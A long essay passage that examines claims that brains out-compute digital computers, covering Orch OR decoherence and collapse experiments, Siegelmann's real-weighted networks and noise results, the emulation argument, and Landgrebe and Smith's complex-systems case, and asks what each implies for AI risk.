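In *Quantum Computation in Brain Microtubules?*, Hagan, Hameroff and Tuszyński estimate that a superposition of a billion tubulins would collapse after half a second. About a thousand neurons would supply that many if a tenth of their tubulin took part.

The outcome of the collapse would make the brain more powerful than a computer. Hameroff (1998) describes this outcome as neither fully deterministic nor random, because a non-computable factor built into spacetime influences it. Penrose suggested in 2018 that similar choices of outcome occur throughout nature and usually mean nothing, but that the brain organises them so that they mean something.

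### Why quantum effects are not enough

Discovering quantum effects in the brain would not be enough to show that brains are more powerful than computers. As Penrose points out, all chemistry depends on quantum mechanics, including the chemistry of neurons. Even if the brain were a quantum computer, it could not compute any function that a Turing machine can't.

An ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one. The state of a quantum computer with *n* quantum bits corresponds to a list of 2ⁿ numbers, and each step of its calculation changes the list according to a known rule. An ordinary computer can store the list and apply the rule. For 300 quantum bits the list has about 10⁹⁰ entries, more than there are atoms in the observable universe, so this kind of simulation is intractable, though computable. A quantum computer may be much faster at some tasks, but it still cannot solve the halting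 problem. Penrose accepts this, and in 2018 he grouped quantum computers with classical ones.

Random collapse would not let brains compute any function that computers can't, either. Suppose a machine tosses coins as it works and gives the right answer more than half the time. An ordinary computer can compute the same function by working through the possible sequences of tosses and taking the majority answer. An endless sequence of random tosses is almost certainly non-computable, meaning that no program prints exactly that sequence, but it does not provide the answers to the halting problem.

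The theory therefore needs all of the following to be true.

- Superpositions in microtubules last long enough to collapse in the way Penrose describes.
- Gravity causes that collapse.
- The outcome depends on something non-computable, and is neither random nor the result of a rule that a computer could follow.
- The brain uses these outcomes when people understand things.

The relevant calculations and experiments concern how long superpositions last and whether gravity makes them collapse.

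### How long a superposition could last in the brain

A superposition lasts only while its surroundings carry no trace of which alternative is the case. Losing it to the surroundings is called decoherence. Tegmark (1999), in *The Importance of Quantum Decoherence in Brain Processes*, gives the example of a tiny grain in a jar of water that is in a superposition of two places a centimetre apart. The first water molecule to hit the grain destroys the superposition for all practical purposes. The brain is warm and wet, so its molecules collide constantly.

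Tegmark estimated how long a quantum superposition could last in neurons and in microtubules. When a neuron fires, about a million sodium ions cross its membrane, so a neuron in a superposition of firing and resting would have about a million ions both inside and outside. Collisions with neighbouring ions or water molecules would end that superposition in about 10⁻²⁰ seconds. For microtubules, he considered an electrical kink that travels along the tube and carries about a thousand times the charge of an electron. Even when he ignored collisions and counted only the electrical influence of the nearest outside ion, the superposition lasted only about 10⁻¹³ seconds. Speech, thought and movement take between a hundredth of a second and a second, which is more than ten billion times as long. Tegmark concluded that the brain is a classical system for the purposes of cognition. He added that a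 better-protected quantum process elsewhere in the brain would not change this, because it would decohere as soon as it interacted with the neurons.

Hagan and colleagues agree with Tegmark about neurons, but reply that Orch OR does not involve superpositions of neurons firing and resting. They also object that Tegmark's kink is not part of the theory. In Orch OR each tubulin is in a superposition of shapes, and its atomic nuclei need to move only by about their own width, which is about ten million times smaller than the distance Tegmark used. They replaced the charge of the kink with the weaker electrical effect of a tubulin molecule, whose positive and negative charges partly cancel, and allowed for the way the surrounding fluid dampens electrical forces. With these changes, they calculated that the superposition would last 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ seconds. They calculate that it would last between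 a hundredth and a tenth of a second if the actin gel keeps disturbances hundreds of nanometres away. They also suggest that the cell's energy supply could sustain the superposition, as a laser's power supply sustains a quantum state at room temperature.

One of their objections is that Tegmark's formula implies that superpositions last longer in warmer surroundings, whereas laboratory superpositions last longer in the cold. They acknowledge that their corrected formula has the same feature, so the objection casts doubt on both his exact figure and theirs.

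Their reply shows that Tegmark did not refute the theory as its supporters state it, but it does not show that the theory works. Without the gel, the longest time they calculate is about 5,000 times too short for the half-second collapse in their own example. With the gel, it is still at least five times too short. A larger superposition would collapse sooner, but it would also contain more molecules for the surroundings to disturb. The basic recalculation uses the electrical properties of a single tubulin, although the collapse requires about a billion of them together. Another recalculation, in *Quantum Models of Mind*, gives 10⁻⁹ seconds for a microtubule's interaction with ions and 10⁻¹⁶ seconds for its interaction with dipoles (molecules with separated positive and negative charge). Published estimates of the same quantity differ by a factor of a thousand trillion, so only a measurement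 in living neurons is likely to settle the matter.

If Tegmark is right, Orch OR is false, because the surroundings destroy the superposition long before gravity can. If Hagan and colleagues are right, a quantum calculation could take place in microtubules, but it would still be computable. They give no new argument for non-computability and refer to Penrose's earlier one.

### Searching for gravitational collapse

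The obvious way to test Penrose's formula is to put a large enough object into a superposition and time its collapse. Penrose and three colleagues proposed doing this with a small mirror, but experimenters cannot yet isolate the mirror well enough from heat and other disturbances. Physicists have instead looked for a side effect of collapse.

The side effect comes from Diósi's version of the theory. Penrose gives only a collapse time, but Diósi also wrote equations for how collapse happens. In those equations, a random disturbance makes all particles jitter slightly, and charged particles that jitter emit radiation. There should be more radiation the smaller R₀ is, where R₀ is the width over which the theory spreads out each particle's mass. R₀ can't be zero, because E would then be infinite and collapse would be instantaneous. Penrose's reasoning suggests setting R₀ to the actual spread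 in the position of an atomic nucleus, which leaves the theory with no adjustable number.

Donadi, Piscicchia and colleagues (2021), in *Underground test of gravity-related wave function collapse*, looked for this radiation at the Gran Sasso laboratory in Italy, where the rock overhead blocks nearly all cosmic rays. They ran a shielded germanium detector for about 62 days. It recorded 576 events in the energy range they analysed. They expected 506 from ordinary radioactivity, and the difference was too small to count as a signal. They concluded that R₀ must be greater than 5.4 × 10⁻¹¹ metres, with 95% probability. The version with no adjustable number sets R₀ to the spread of the nuclei, which is only about 5 × 10⁻¹² metres in the germanium crystal. Because the expected radiation grows with the inverse cube of R₀, that value would have produced roughly 140,000 extra events, so this version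 is wrong.

The Majorana Demonstrator, another germanium detector, raised the lower limit on R₀ further in 2022. XENONnT, a dark-matter detector filled with liquid xenon, has since raised it to 4.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ metres, about eight times the Gran Sasso limit. Diósi's equations could still be right if R₀ is larger than that.

Curceanu and colleagues, who include Diósi and others from the original experiment, reject later claims that the Gran Sasso result rules out gravity-related collapse altogether. The radiation follows from Diósi's equations, and Penrose's argument predicts none. They write that Penrose's formula for the collapse time "was not tested at all". Other equations could give the same collapse time with less radiation, but their supporters would have to state and test them too.

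Collapse in Diósi's equations is random, which matters more for the superiority premise because a computer with a source of random numbers can simulate it. If the detector had found the predicted radiation, it would have supported a kind of gravitational collapse that gives the brain no advantage over a Turing machine. Hameroff and Penrose (2014) say in *Consciousness in the universe* that the quantum processes in microtubules end according to the Diósi–Penrose scheme. To make that scheme non-computable, they need a different account of what determines the outcome, and nobody has stated one in a form that physicists could test.

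### Anaesthetics and quantum effects in proteins

Supporters of Orch OR also cite anaesthetics as evidence. According to Hagan and colleagues, anaesthetic gases disturb weak quantum forces inside various brain proteins, and such forces help determine a protein's shape. If anaesthetics work partly by acting on tubulin, the protein that makes up microtubules, then microtubules may play a part in consciousness, as Hameroff believes. But microtubules are also part of the cell's scaffolding, so an anaesthetic that affected them could disrupt neurons without ending any superposition. Knowing where anaesthetics act would therefore not settle whether the brain is computable.

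Hagan and colleagues also cite evidence of quantum effects in whole proteins, including signs of coherent quantum states in ferritin, a protein that stores iron. These findings weaken the objection that biological molecules are too large for quantum behaviour. They do not show that superpositions in tubulin carry information in the brain, or that they last anywhere near as long as Orch OR needs. Ordinary quantum mechanics also allows these effects, so they are no reason to think the brain does anything non-computable.

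None of this work, from Tegmark's estimate to the XENONnT limit, is evidence for or against non-computability. The case for non-computability still rests on Penrose's argument from Gödel's theorem. If that argument fails, the brain could be no more powerful than a quantum computer even if Orch OR is right about everything else.

### What Penrose and Marks conclude about AI

At the 2018 summit, an audience member asked Penrose about Hawking's fear that AI could threaten human existence. Penrose answered that he would see a threat if people made devices that went beyond computers and used the part of physics that he believes consciousness is built from. He saw no reason in principle why such a device would have to be biological. He thought it was far in the future, and wondered whether the human race would survive long enough to build one.

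Earlier in the session he had raised a different concern, that such devices might feel pain and people were not ready for the ethical problems. He said present computers feel nothing, so their owners can kick them or throw them away. He was thinking mainly about consciousness and did not explain why a machine would have to be conscious to be dangerous. He expects unconscious machines to achieve a great deal. He compared them to the cerebellum, the part of the brain that lets a pianist or tennis player perform without thinking about each movement, and thought AI might well equal it.

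The engineer Robert Marks reaches a similar conclusion in *Not to Worry–AI Isn’t Going to Take Over* (Marks 2023, first published in 2017). He argues that computers can only follow algorithms, that Turing proved there are tasks no algorithm can perform, and that consciousness, understanding and creativity are beyond computers too. He cites Orch OR as a possible physical explanation of how the brain produces them. If engineers could turn the theory into a working machine, he writes, people should be very afraid, but he sees no reason to worry on this account while computers merely gain speed and memory.

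Turing's theorem shows that some functions are non-computable, but not that understanding depends on one of them. Marks needs a separate reason to think it does, and Orch OR cannot supply one because the theory assumes that understanding is non-computable. Mind Matters' *Human Consciousness May Not Be Computable* (2018) calls the theory a controversial and largely unexplored conjecture, yet ends with almost the same reassurance about a self-aware machine like Skynet, the computer in the *Terminator* films. An unconfirmed conjecture is a poor reason to be confident that a danger does not exist.

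Marks agrees with Elon Musk that people might produce something harmful by accident. He blames the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey* on careless programmers who failed to specify that human lives mattered more than the mission. Researchers who warn of catastrophe worry about much the same failure in far more capable systems, and they doubt that careful programming alone will prevent it.

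### Whether engineers could use the same physics

In his answer about Hawking, Penrose concedes that AI need not be a classical computer, a point Chalmers had made in reply to him eight years earlier. Chalmers gives the same reply to Dreyfus, who denied that the brain works by following rules about symbols but allowed that it might work mechanically in some other way. People could try to build something that uses the brain's mechanism, whatever it is.

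If Penrose is right, engineers could not match the brain by simulating it on a digital computer, because the simulation would go wrong wherever collapse mattered. They would have to build a device in which the right kind of collapse takes place. Evolution gives some reason to think this is possible, since on Penrose's account it produced such a device without foresight. Chalmers acknowledges that evolution might have needed extraordinary luck, or a history too complicated to repeat, but he finds it more plausible that intelligence arose by ordinary mechanical means. Engineers who understood the physics would also be well placed to improve on the brain's design, for example by making larger devices or shielding them better.

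Another route, which Chalmers discusses, is to enhance human brains with drugs, genetic changes, surgery or implants. This would not require anyone to understand collapse, because an enhanced brain would keep its microtubules and whatever they do. He expects the slowness of biological tissue to limit this approach, so it is more likely to be an early stage of an intelligence explosion than the whole of one.

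The exception Chalmers allows is a non-physical influence on behaviour that nobody can emulate or recreate. This would require a form of dualism, the view that the mind is not physical. Dualists who think that consciousness is non-physical but doesn't affect behaviour can't object to human-level AI on these grounds, because a machine could behave like a person without being conscious. Chalmers points out that even if something non-physical does affect behaviour, people might find a way to reproduce it or its effects. He is sympathetic to some kinds of dualism, but not persuaded of the kind that would prevent AI.

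Penrose cannot use this exception, because he rejects the idea that understanding enters the head by magic and looks for its source in physics. His theory makes the brain's special ability something that matter can have, so at most it implies a delay before machines have it too. Nobody knows how long that delay would be. It might be very long, since physicists would first have to find the correct theory of collapse and engineers would then have to control collapse in a device, but ordinary computers could shorten it by helping with the research. The delay would not apply to any AI that could cause a catastrophe without the special ability. Only the dualist version of the premise could rule out human-level AI permanently, and neither Orch OR nor any of the experiments supports that version.

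## The claim that analog signals let brains exceed digital computers

A digital computer stores everything as strings of digits, while many quantities in the brain seem to vary smoothly. The voltage across a neuron's membrane can be −65 millivolts, −64, or anything in between. If such a quantity is a real number with infinitely many digits, it may be one of the many real numbers that no program can print, and a single cell would then hold something no computer can produce. This argument for the superiority premise does not need new physics of the kind Penrose proposed. In the 1990s the computer scientist Hava Siegelmann proved that idealised neural networks containing such numbers can compute things that Turing machines cannot. The proof assumes unlimited precision and no noise, but real neurons are noisy and have limited precision.

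Computing beyond the reach of a Turing machine is called hypercomputation. In 1939 Turing described an imaginary hypercomputer, which he called an O-machine. It is a Turing machine with an "oracle", a box that returns the answer to some non-computable question whenever the machine queries it. According to Communications of the ACM, Turing gave no indication of how anyone might build the box. Siegelmann's networks are interesting because they seem to need only neurons instead of an oracle.

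### What real-valued weights add

Each neuron in these networks has a value between 0 and 1. At every step, it multiplies the values of the other neurons and any outside inputs by fixed numbers called weights, then adds the results. The sum becomes the neuron's new value, except that a sum below 0 becomes 0 and a sum above 1 becomes 1. The network has a finite number of neurons, and its inputs and outputs are finite strings of 0s and 1s.

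What such a network can compute depends on its weights. According to *A Survey on Analog Models of Computation* (2018), a network with whole-number weights is essentially a finite automaton, a machine with a fixed number of states and no tape. A finite automaton can check whether a string contains an even number of 1s, because it only has to remember whether the count so far is even or odd. But it can't check whether strings of any length contain as many 0s as 1s, because the count it would have to remember has no upper limit.

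If its weights are fractions, the network can compute whatever a Turing machine can, and no more. *Turing Computability with Neural Nets* (Siegelmann and Sontag, 1991) describes a network of fewer than 100,000 neurons that simulates a universal Turing machine. *Formal Language Theory Meets Modern NLP* (2021) explains that a handful of neurons can store the entire tape, because a neuron's value can have as many digits as the calculation needs.

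Networks with arbitrary real weights can compute things that a Turing machine cannot, as *Computation Beyond the Turing Limit* (Siegelmann, 1995) explained in *Science*. For example, if all computer programs are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, we can define a number *r* in base 4 whose *n*th digit after the point is 3 if program *n* eventually stops and 1 if it runs forever. No program can print the digits of *r*, because that would solve the halting problem. But a network that has *r* as a weight can read them with simple arithmetic. Multiplying *r* by 4 and subtracting 2 gives at least 1 if the first digit is 3, and less than 0 if it is 1. The neuron limits its output to between 0 and 1, so it outputs exactly 1 or 0. To move on to the next digit, the network multiplies *r* by 4 and subtracts the digit it has just read.

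Suppose that program 1 stops, program 2 runs forever and program 3 stops. Then *r* begins 0.313 in base 4. If we ignore the later digits, *r* is 3/4 + 1/16 + 3/64 = 0.859375.

| Program | Current number | 4 × number − 2 | After the cut-off | Answer | Number left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.859375 | 1.4375 | 1 | Stops | 0.4375 |
| 2 | 0.4375 | −0.25 | 0 | Runs for ever | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 | Stops | 0 |

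With all the digits of *r* in place, the network could answer the question for any program by repeating the procedure often enough.

Siegelmann and Eduardo Sontag worked out how far this power extends by comparing their networks to Turing machines that receive "advice", an extra string of symbols that is the same for all inputs of a given length. There are 2ⁿ possible inputs of length *n*, so a long enough advice string can list the right answer to each one. A network with the right real weight can therefore compute any yes-or-no function of strings, given time that grows exponentially with *n*.

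The advantage is much smaller when running time is limited. Siegelmann and Sontag (1994), in *Analog computation via neural networks*, considered networks whose running time grows only as a fixed power of the input's length. These networks still exceed Turing machines, but they probably cannot solve the search problems called NP-hard, such as finding whether any assignment of true and false to the variables in a long logical formula makes it true. A brain with non-computable weights might therefore store answers to the halting problem and still be unable to solve these search problems quickly.

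### Davis's objection

The logician Martin Davis thought that the extra power of Siegelmann's networks came from what she had built into them. In *Precision and Turing-computability* (2002), he wrote that the weights are in effect inputs, and that "by allowing arbitrary inputs, she gets arbitrary outputs". In the example above, *r* already contains every answer and the network only looks them up. Davis was replying to José Félix Costa, who had pointed out that the networks' official inputs are finite and that their exact match with Turing machines that take advice is a substantial result. Davis did not dispute the mathematics of time limits, but he objected to the claim that it took anyone beyond the Turing limit.

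A supporter could answer that nature might supply the number, so nobody has to put it into a brain. Siegelmann conjectured in 1995 that a chaotic system she calls the analog shift map, which has the same power as her networks, describes natural phenomena. In one of her illustrations, a particle bounces between mirrors, and its position represents the contents of a Turing machine's tape. But the particle can outdo a Turing machine only if the shape of one mirror encodes the whole infinite list of advice. The illustration puts the non-computable number in a mirror instead of a network weight, but doesn't explain how it got there.

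Chance is unlikely to supply a useful one, because random digits have nothing to do with which programs stop. Natural selection is no more likely to, because a finite number of ancestors living finite lives could have tested only finitely many digits.

Siegelmann and Jérémie Cabessa later proved that networks whose weights change over time can exceed Turing machines even if every weight is a fraction. They suggested that evolution might play a crucial role in what neural networks can compute. *Computability and Complexity of Unconventional Computing Devices* (2017) replies that the changes in their model come from outside, not from the network or from feedback from an environment. The weights are supplied as a sequence of increasingly precise fractions, which is again a form of advice, and this lets the network exceed a Turing machine only if the sequence is itself non-computable.

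Another version, described on UMass' *Super-Turing Computation* page, uses fixed fractions and a biased coin. The chance of heads is a real number *p*, and the neurons receive only the results of the tosses. A network can estimate *p* from many tosses and so recover its digits, but each further binary digit takes about four times as many tosses. A network that recovered ten binary digits after roughly a million tosses would need about a trillion for twenty. A fair coin would add nothing, for the reason given earlier about random collapse. The coin's bias has to be non-computable and never drift.

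No one could verify that a device was a hypercomputer just by watching it. In *Why there is no such discipline as hypercomputation*, Davis imagines engineers unveiling a machine that prints a non-computable sequence of numbers. However long the audience waits, it sees only finitely many numbers, and every finite list is also the beginning of some computable sequence. To believe the engineers, people would need a well-tested physical theory of how the machine works, and no such theory exists for brains.

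### How noise removes the advantage

Siegelmann responds to the objection about infinite precision by noting that a calculation of *q* steps needs only *q* binary digits of each weight. But a weight with a million digits is a fraction that an ordinary computer can store. So for any limited number of steps, some ordinary program can do everything the network does. The network can do more only if there is no limit on the length of calculations, and then ever more digits of its weights must be exactly right.

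Noise prevents analog signals from making brains more powerful than digital computers. In *On the Effect of Analog Noise in Discrete-Time Analog Computations*, Maass and Orponen studied systems whose state, such as the list of all the neurons' values, is a point in a bounded region. Noise moves this point at random after each step. They required only that the system give the right answer with a probability above one-half by some fixed margin. They proved that such a system can recognise only what a finite automaton can, however small the noise, however long the system runs and whatever real numbers it uses as weights. The result needs only a mild assumption about the smoothness of the noise distribution, and it also covers networks of neurons that communicate by spikes, as most neurons in the brain do.

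This is because noise blurs neighbouring states together. If two different inputs leave a network with almost the same probabilities of being in each state, no later step can reliably produce different answers. In a bounded region with noise everywhere, only finitely many of these probability distributions differ enough to produce reliably different answers. The network therefore effectively has finitely many states, and the distant digits of *r* are lost.

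Some kinds of noise limit networks even more. In *A Precise Characterization of the Class of Languages Recognized by Neural Nets*, Maass and Sontag considered Gaussian noise, which follows a bell curve and occasionally produces a large jump. A network with this noise cannot even recognise whether a string of arbitrary length began with a 0, because each step erases at least some fixed fraction of the difference that the first symbol made. If the fraction is 1%, less than a twenty-thousandth of the difference remains after a thousand steps.

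The theorems show that noisy analog parts do not take a system beyond a Turing machine. Siegelmann herself co-wrote *On probabilistic analog automata* (Ben-Hur, Roitershtein and Siegelmann, 2003), which generalised the earlier results and found that finite automata are the limit for noisy analog systems under very mild conditions. These results do not show that brains are weaker than laptops. A laptop also has noisy transistors and finite memory, so in the strict sense it too is no more than a finite automaton. Engineers make errors so rare that the difference from a Turing machine hardly matters in practice, and a person can extend their memory by writing things down.

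Real neurons fall far short of unlimited precision. By Tegmark's figure, about a million sodium ions cross the membrane when a neuron fires. Ions come in whole numbers, so even a cell that registered every one could distinguish only about a million levels, or 20 binary digits. Connections between neurons seem to be less precise. In 2015 Thomas Bartol, Terrence Sejnowski and colleagues measured synapses in a small piece of rat brain and estimated that they came in about 26 distinguishable sizes, which is less than five binary digits each. A brain has a vast number of synapses, but the total number of digits is still finite. The precision of artificial analog hardware is also limited, and *On the possible Computational Power of the Human Mind* lists noise and limited range among the causes.

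### Siegelmann on learning

Siegelmann also has an argument that does not mention infinite precision. In *Turing on Super-Turing and Adaptivity* (2013), she claims that a Turing machine can compute only what it was programmed to compute and cannot learn or adapt, whereas living things do both. Her example is Watson, the IBM computer that beat human champions at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011 but could not have handled a task outside its program.

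Digital computers need not be as narrow as Watson. A program can change its own stored numbers in response to examples. Engineers train the networks behind systems such as ChatGPT this way, using only digital arithmetic with a limited number of digits. Siegelmann is right that the Turing machine of 1936 follows a fixed table of rules, but a fixed rule for learning can still produce behaviour that the programmer never specified.

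Her work gives little reason to hope that the brain's analog nature will keep AI in check. She wrote in 1995 that computers built on super-Turing principles should be able to model phenomena that existing machines model poorly, and in 2013 she urged AI researchers to consider such designs. If intelligence depended on smoothly varying signals, engineers could build machines that use them, and they have been building analog circuits for longer than digital ones.

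### The physical Church–Turing thesis

Siegelmann presented her networks as a challenge to the Church–Turing thesis, which she took to be the claim that no physical system can be more powerful than a Turing machine. That claim is the physical Church–Turing thesis, and a perfectly working version of her network would refute it. The original thesis is only about calculation by rote, as done by a clerk with paper and pencil. It would survive because a clerk cannot use a weight with infinitely many digits.

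In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed the best-known version of the physical thesis, that a universal computer operating by finite means can perfectly simulate every finitely realisable physical system. He saw that smoothly varying quantities were a problem for this. A classical system has a continuous range of possible states, but a Turing machine has only as many possible finite inputs as there are whole numbers, so most of the states have no exact description. He therefore stated his principle for a universal quantum computer, which can match quantum systems exactly, unlike a Turing machine. This adds no new computable functions, because an ordinary computer can simulate a quantum one.

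Deutsch's principle is a conjecture about nature, and it could be false while the original thesis is true. In a universe where some physical constant had the digits of *r* and people could measure it as precisely as they liked, physicists could solve the halting problem by measuring that constant, even though clerks could calculate no more than ours can. The main evidence that we do not live in such a universe is that nobody has found a process that computes a non-computable function, and that noise, atoms and quantum effects limit the precision of every measurement.

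The idea that the equations of physics are always computable has mathematical exceptions. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards found that a wave obeying the ordinary wave equation can start in a computable state and later reach a non-computable one. But the starting wave has to be jagged at ever smaller scales, and no wave in air or water is, because both are made of molecules. In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) object to relying on Deutsch's principle for a different reason. They argue that a system may be computable in principle even if nobody can obtain the equations and measurements needed to simulate it.

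### The emulation argument

If brains are physical systems and computers can simulate physical systems, it seems a computer could do what a brain does. Chalmers turns this into an argument for human-level AI.

1. The human brain is a machine.
2. People will have the capacity to emulate this machine before long.
3. If they emulate it, there will be AI.
4. So, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long.

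Chalmers supports premise 1 by comparing the brain with the body's other organs, all of which appear to be machines. Premise 3 is nearly true by definition, since he measures intelligence by behaviour, which an emulation reproduces. The argument depends mostly on premise 2. He derives it from the claims that a computer can simulate microphysical processes as closely as anyone likes and that simulating them closely enough will emulate any machine.

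Several people disputed these steps when the *Journal of Consciousness Studies* invited replies to Chalmers. Awret (2012) summarises their objections in *Introduction*. The neuroscientist Susan Greenfield argued that the brain is not computational. Francis Heylighen, an AI researcher, argued that a brain does not process symbols in isolation, because it is inseparable from its surroundings. The philosopher Arkady Plotnitsky denied that computers can simulate microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and concluded that the argument gives no good reason to expect AI soon.

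One argument for Plotnitsky's denial is that quantum mechanics gives only probabilities for many individual events, so no simulation could predict exactly what a particular atom or person will do next. Exact prediction also fails for chaotic systems, even in classical physics, because a tiny error in the starting conditions grows until the forecast is useless. A simulated brain would therefore soon have different thoughts from the original.

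But an emulation only has to behave as a person might have behaved, not predict that person's future, so it can choose random outcomes with the right probabilities. Noise in real brains also limits the precision it needs. If thermal noise scrambles every digit of a voltage after the sixth, the brain cannot be relying on the seventh, and a simulation that keeps ten digits and adds suitable noise leaves out nothing that matters. A person whose neurons received slightly different random noise this morning would still be intelligent. To answer this objection, a defender of Plotnitsky's position would have to identify a process in the brain that is sensitive to unlimited detail yet immune to noise.

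Heylighen's objection is harder to dismiss in practice. An emulated brain would need a body, or a good simulation of one, and something to see and do. That makes the project larger but doesn't put it beyond computers in principle. Chalmers himself thought in 2010 that most neuroscientists considered the popular timetables for brain emulation too optimistic, and "before long" in premise 2 allows for centuries.

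### Wolfram's principle

In *A New Kind of Science* (2002), the physicist and software developer Stephen Wolfram proposed that almost all processes that are not obviously simple are computations of equal sophistication. He called this the Principle of Computational Equivalence. On this view, turbulent water computes at the same level as a brain, and nothing in nature exceeds that level.

Wolfram's favourite evidence comes from very simple systems such as Rule 110, a row of black and white cells that all update at the same time. A cell turns white if it and both its neighbours are black, or if it and its right-hand neighbour are both white. Otherwise it turns black. Wolfram's assistant Matthew Cook proved that, with a suitable starting pattern, Rule 110 can carry out any computation that a Turing machine can. But a proof for one rule does not establish the principle for nearly every complicated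 process in nature. The ordinary claim that brains and computers can compute the same functions does not depend on that principle.

Wolfram does not treat the principle as a guarantee of safety. He connects it with computational irreducibility, the idea that for many systems there is no quicker way to find out what they will do than to run them. In a 2023 essay about whether AI will end human history, he argued that people must therefore either restrict an AI until its behaviour is predictable, and lose much of its usefulness, or let it use its full computational power and accept surprises. He compared living among such systems to living with the forces of nature, which people also cannot fully predict or control. This comparison offers limited reassurance, because a capable AI with harmful goals, unlike a storm, might adapt to defeat people's defences.

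### Undecidability in physics

In 2025 the physicists Mir Faizal, Lawrence Krauss and two colleagues tried to refute the physical thesis with Gödel's theorem in *Consequences of Undecidability in Physics on the Theory of Everything*. They treated a final theory of physics as a formal system from which space and time should follow by calculation. Any such system leaves some truths unproved, so they inferred that some physical facts are beyond every algorithm and accessible only to "non-algorithmic understanding". They also concluded that the universe cannot be a computer simulation.

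The inference fails because a system can be simulated even if some truths about it can't be proved. Rule 110 is a counterexample. A child with squared paper can work out each new row from the last, and a computer can simulate as many rows as its memory and time allow. Yet because Rule 110 can simulate any Turing machine, no program can answer every question about what its patterns will eventually do. The same is true of any universal computer. If physics also contains undecidable questions about the distant future, it may still be computable at every step. The appeal to non-algorithmic understanding also relies on Lucas and Penrose's claim that people can see truths which no formal system proves, so it faces the same difficulties.

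### What computational equivalence leaves open

If the physical thesis is true, or if noise erases any non-computable detail, brains and general-purpose computers can compute the same functions given enough time and memory. Yampolskiy (2017), in *The Singularity May Be Near*, goes further, claiming that the original Church–Turing thesis makes human-level intelligence equivalent to a universal Turing machine. The thesis does not establish this, because it concerns people calculating by rote. His claim that undecidable problems do not prevent an intelligence explosion is better supported, because a machine could be superintelligent without solving the halting problem, just as people are intelligent without solving it.

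Systems that are equivalent in this sense can still differ in speed and cost. Suppose that emulating one second of a brain's activity takes 10¹⁵ elementary operations. A clerk performing one operation a second would need more than 30 million years to complete the same computation, which is far too slow to pose a danger. Whether a machine can do the work quickly and cheaply enough to matter is an engineering question that theorems about Turing machines can't settle.

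Equivalence also doesn't provide a way to find the program. It implies only that some program would behave as a brain does. There are about 10³⁰¹ different strings of just 1,000 binary digits, and the program would be much longer than that, so nobody could find it by trying every possibility. People would have to copy the brain in detail, understand how it works, or train a system until it acquires the same abilities, and any of these might be too difficult.

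## The claim that human intelligence cannot be modelled mathematically

A program that behaves like a brain may exist even if nobody can ever find it. Jobst Landgrebe, who founded a German AI company, and the philosopher Barry Smith argue that nobody will find one, because human mathematics cannot capture human intelligence. Their book, *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World: Artificial Intelligence without Fear* (2025, first published in 2022), is the fullest current attempt to argue from the premise that brains are more powerful than computers to the conclusion that AI is not a threat. It belongs to a tradition that includes Dreyfus, whose argument lost much of its force when machines began to learn.

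### Dreyfus on skills and rules

When Dreyfus published *What Computers Can't Do* in 1972, most AI programs applied rules that programmers had written. He argued that much human ability is skill that such rules cannot capture. Most people who can ride a bicycle, for example, could not write instructions that would teach a beginner to ride. People acquire skills by having a body, growing up and taking part in a culture. Computers do none of these things, so Dreyfus concluded that they could not acquire general intelligence.

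A neural network can learn to recognise faces from examples without any programmer having to know the rule. In *Computers will not acquire general intelligence*, Fjelland (2024) quotes the AI researchers Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's reply to Dreyfus, that a better title for his book would have been "What First-Order Logical Rule-Based Systems Without Learning Can't Do".

Fjelland nevertheless thinks that Dreyfus was basically right and that chatbots still have the weaknesses he described. One example is judging how long to pause in a conversation. The right length differs between a memorial dinner and an argument among Parisian intellectuals, and it changes if the other person glances at a phone. Nobody could list all the rules for this, but that no longer shows that a machine couldn't learn it. Landgrebe and Smith try to explain why a machine couldn't.

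### Complex systems

In their paper of October 2026, Landgrebe and Smith argue roughly as follows.

1. A computer executes algorithms, and an algorithm implements a mathematical model.
2. Human intelligence comes from a complex system, the human organism in its natural and social surroundings.
3. People can model complex systems only partially, approximately and for limited purposes.
4. Intelligent behaviour requires the whole system to function, so a partial model will not reproduce it.
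5. So no computer program can have human-level intelligence.

"Complex" is a technical term here. Its opposite is a "logic system", whose behaviour people can capture in explicit equations. Simon (2023), in a review of the book, lists the seven features that it attributes to complex systems:

- their parts and boundaries change over time
- they contain different kinds of parts, which interact in different ways
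- several of the basic forces of physics act in them together
- they are non-ergodic, a term explained below
- a supply of energy keeps them from settling into equilibrium
- their boundary with their surroundings, and the states they can be in, depend on context
- they are chaotic, so small differences at the start can become large ones later.

The weather and the stock market are standard examples of complex systems. In a reply to critics, Landgrebe and Smith (2024) say that a system with even one of these features is complex, and that human intelligence has all of them.

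Simon agrees that such systems are hard to model but suspects that good enough approximations are sometimes available. Even three bodies attracting one another by gravity can move chaotically, and their equations have no general closed-form solution. Yet NASA landed a spacecraft on an asteroid about 200 million miles away and brought samples back to Earth. A living brain is far harder to model than an asteroid's orbit, but the example shows that an approximate model can be enough for a demanding task. Establishing step 4 would require showing that no approximation is good enough for intelligence.

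An earlier version of the argument has already faced a test of this kind. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, Landgrebe and Smith (2019) argued that the behaviour found in human dialogue cannot be modelled mathematically, so no program can emulate it. Dormehl (2022) interviewed them for *Why AI will never rule the world* that September, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and Landgrebe recalled telling customers who wanted chatbots that "they won't work".

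Landgrebe and Smith deny that ChatGPT changed anything. They consider it a narrow system with a very large repertoire, able to respond only to prompts that relate to its training material. They also point out that after a few exchanges there are more possible conversations than stars in the galaxy, so nobody could collect examples of them all. But a learner does not need them all. A program that can add does not store every possible sum, and children understand sentences they have never heard. The argument would work only if old conversations had too little in common with new ones to learn from. The fluency of chatbots suggests that old and new conversations have a great deal in common, though it does not show that chatbots can handle every conversation a person can.

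### Ergodicity and the gamble

The formal part of the argument concerns ergodicity, which is about whether one long history is representative of all the possibilities. Suppose a rule T takes a system from each state *x* to the next, and the probabilities of the different states stay the same as the system evolves. The system is ergodic if nobody can divide its states into two groups, each with a probability above zero, such that it never moves from one group to the other. The American mathematician George Birkhoff proved in 1931 that in an ergodic system

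[*f*(*x*) + *f*(T*x*) + … + *f*(Tⁿ⁻¹*x*)] / *n* → E[*f*]

as *n* grows, for almost every starting state. Here *f* is any quantity that has an average. The left side is its average over one history of *n* steps, and the right side, E[*f*], is its average over all possible states.

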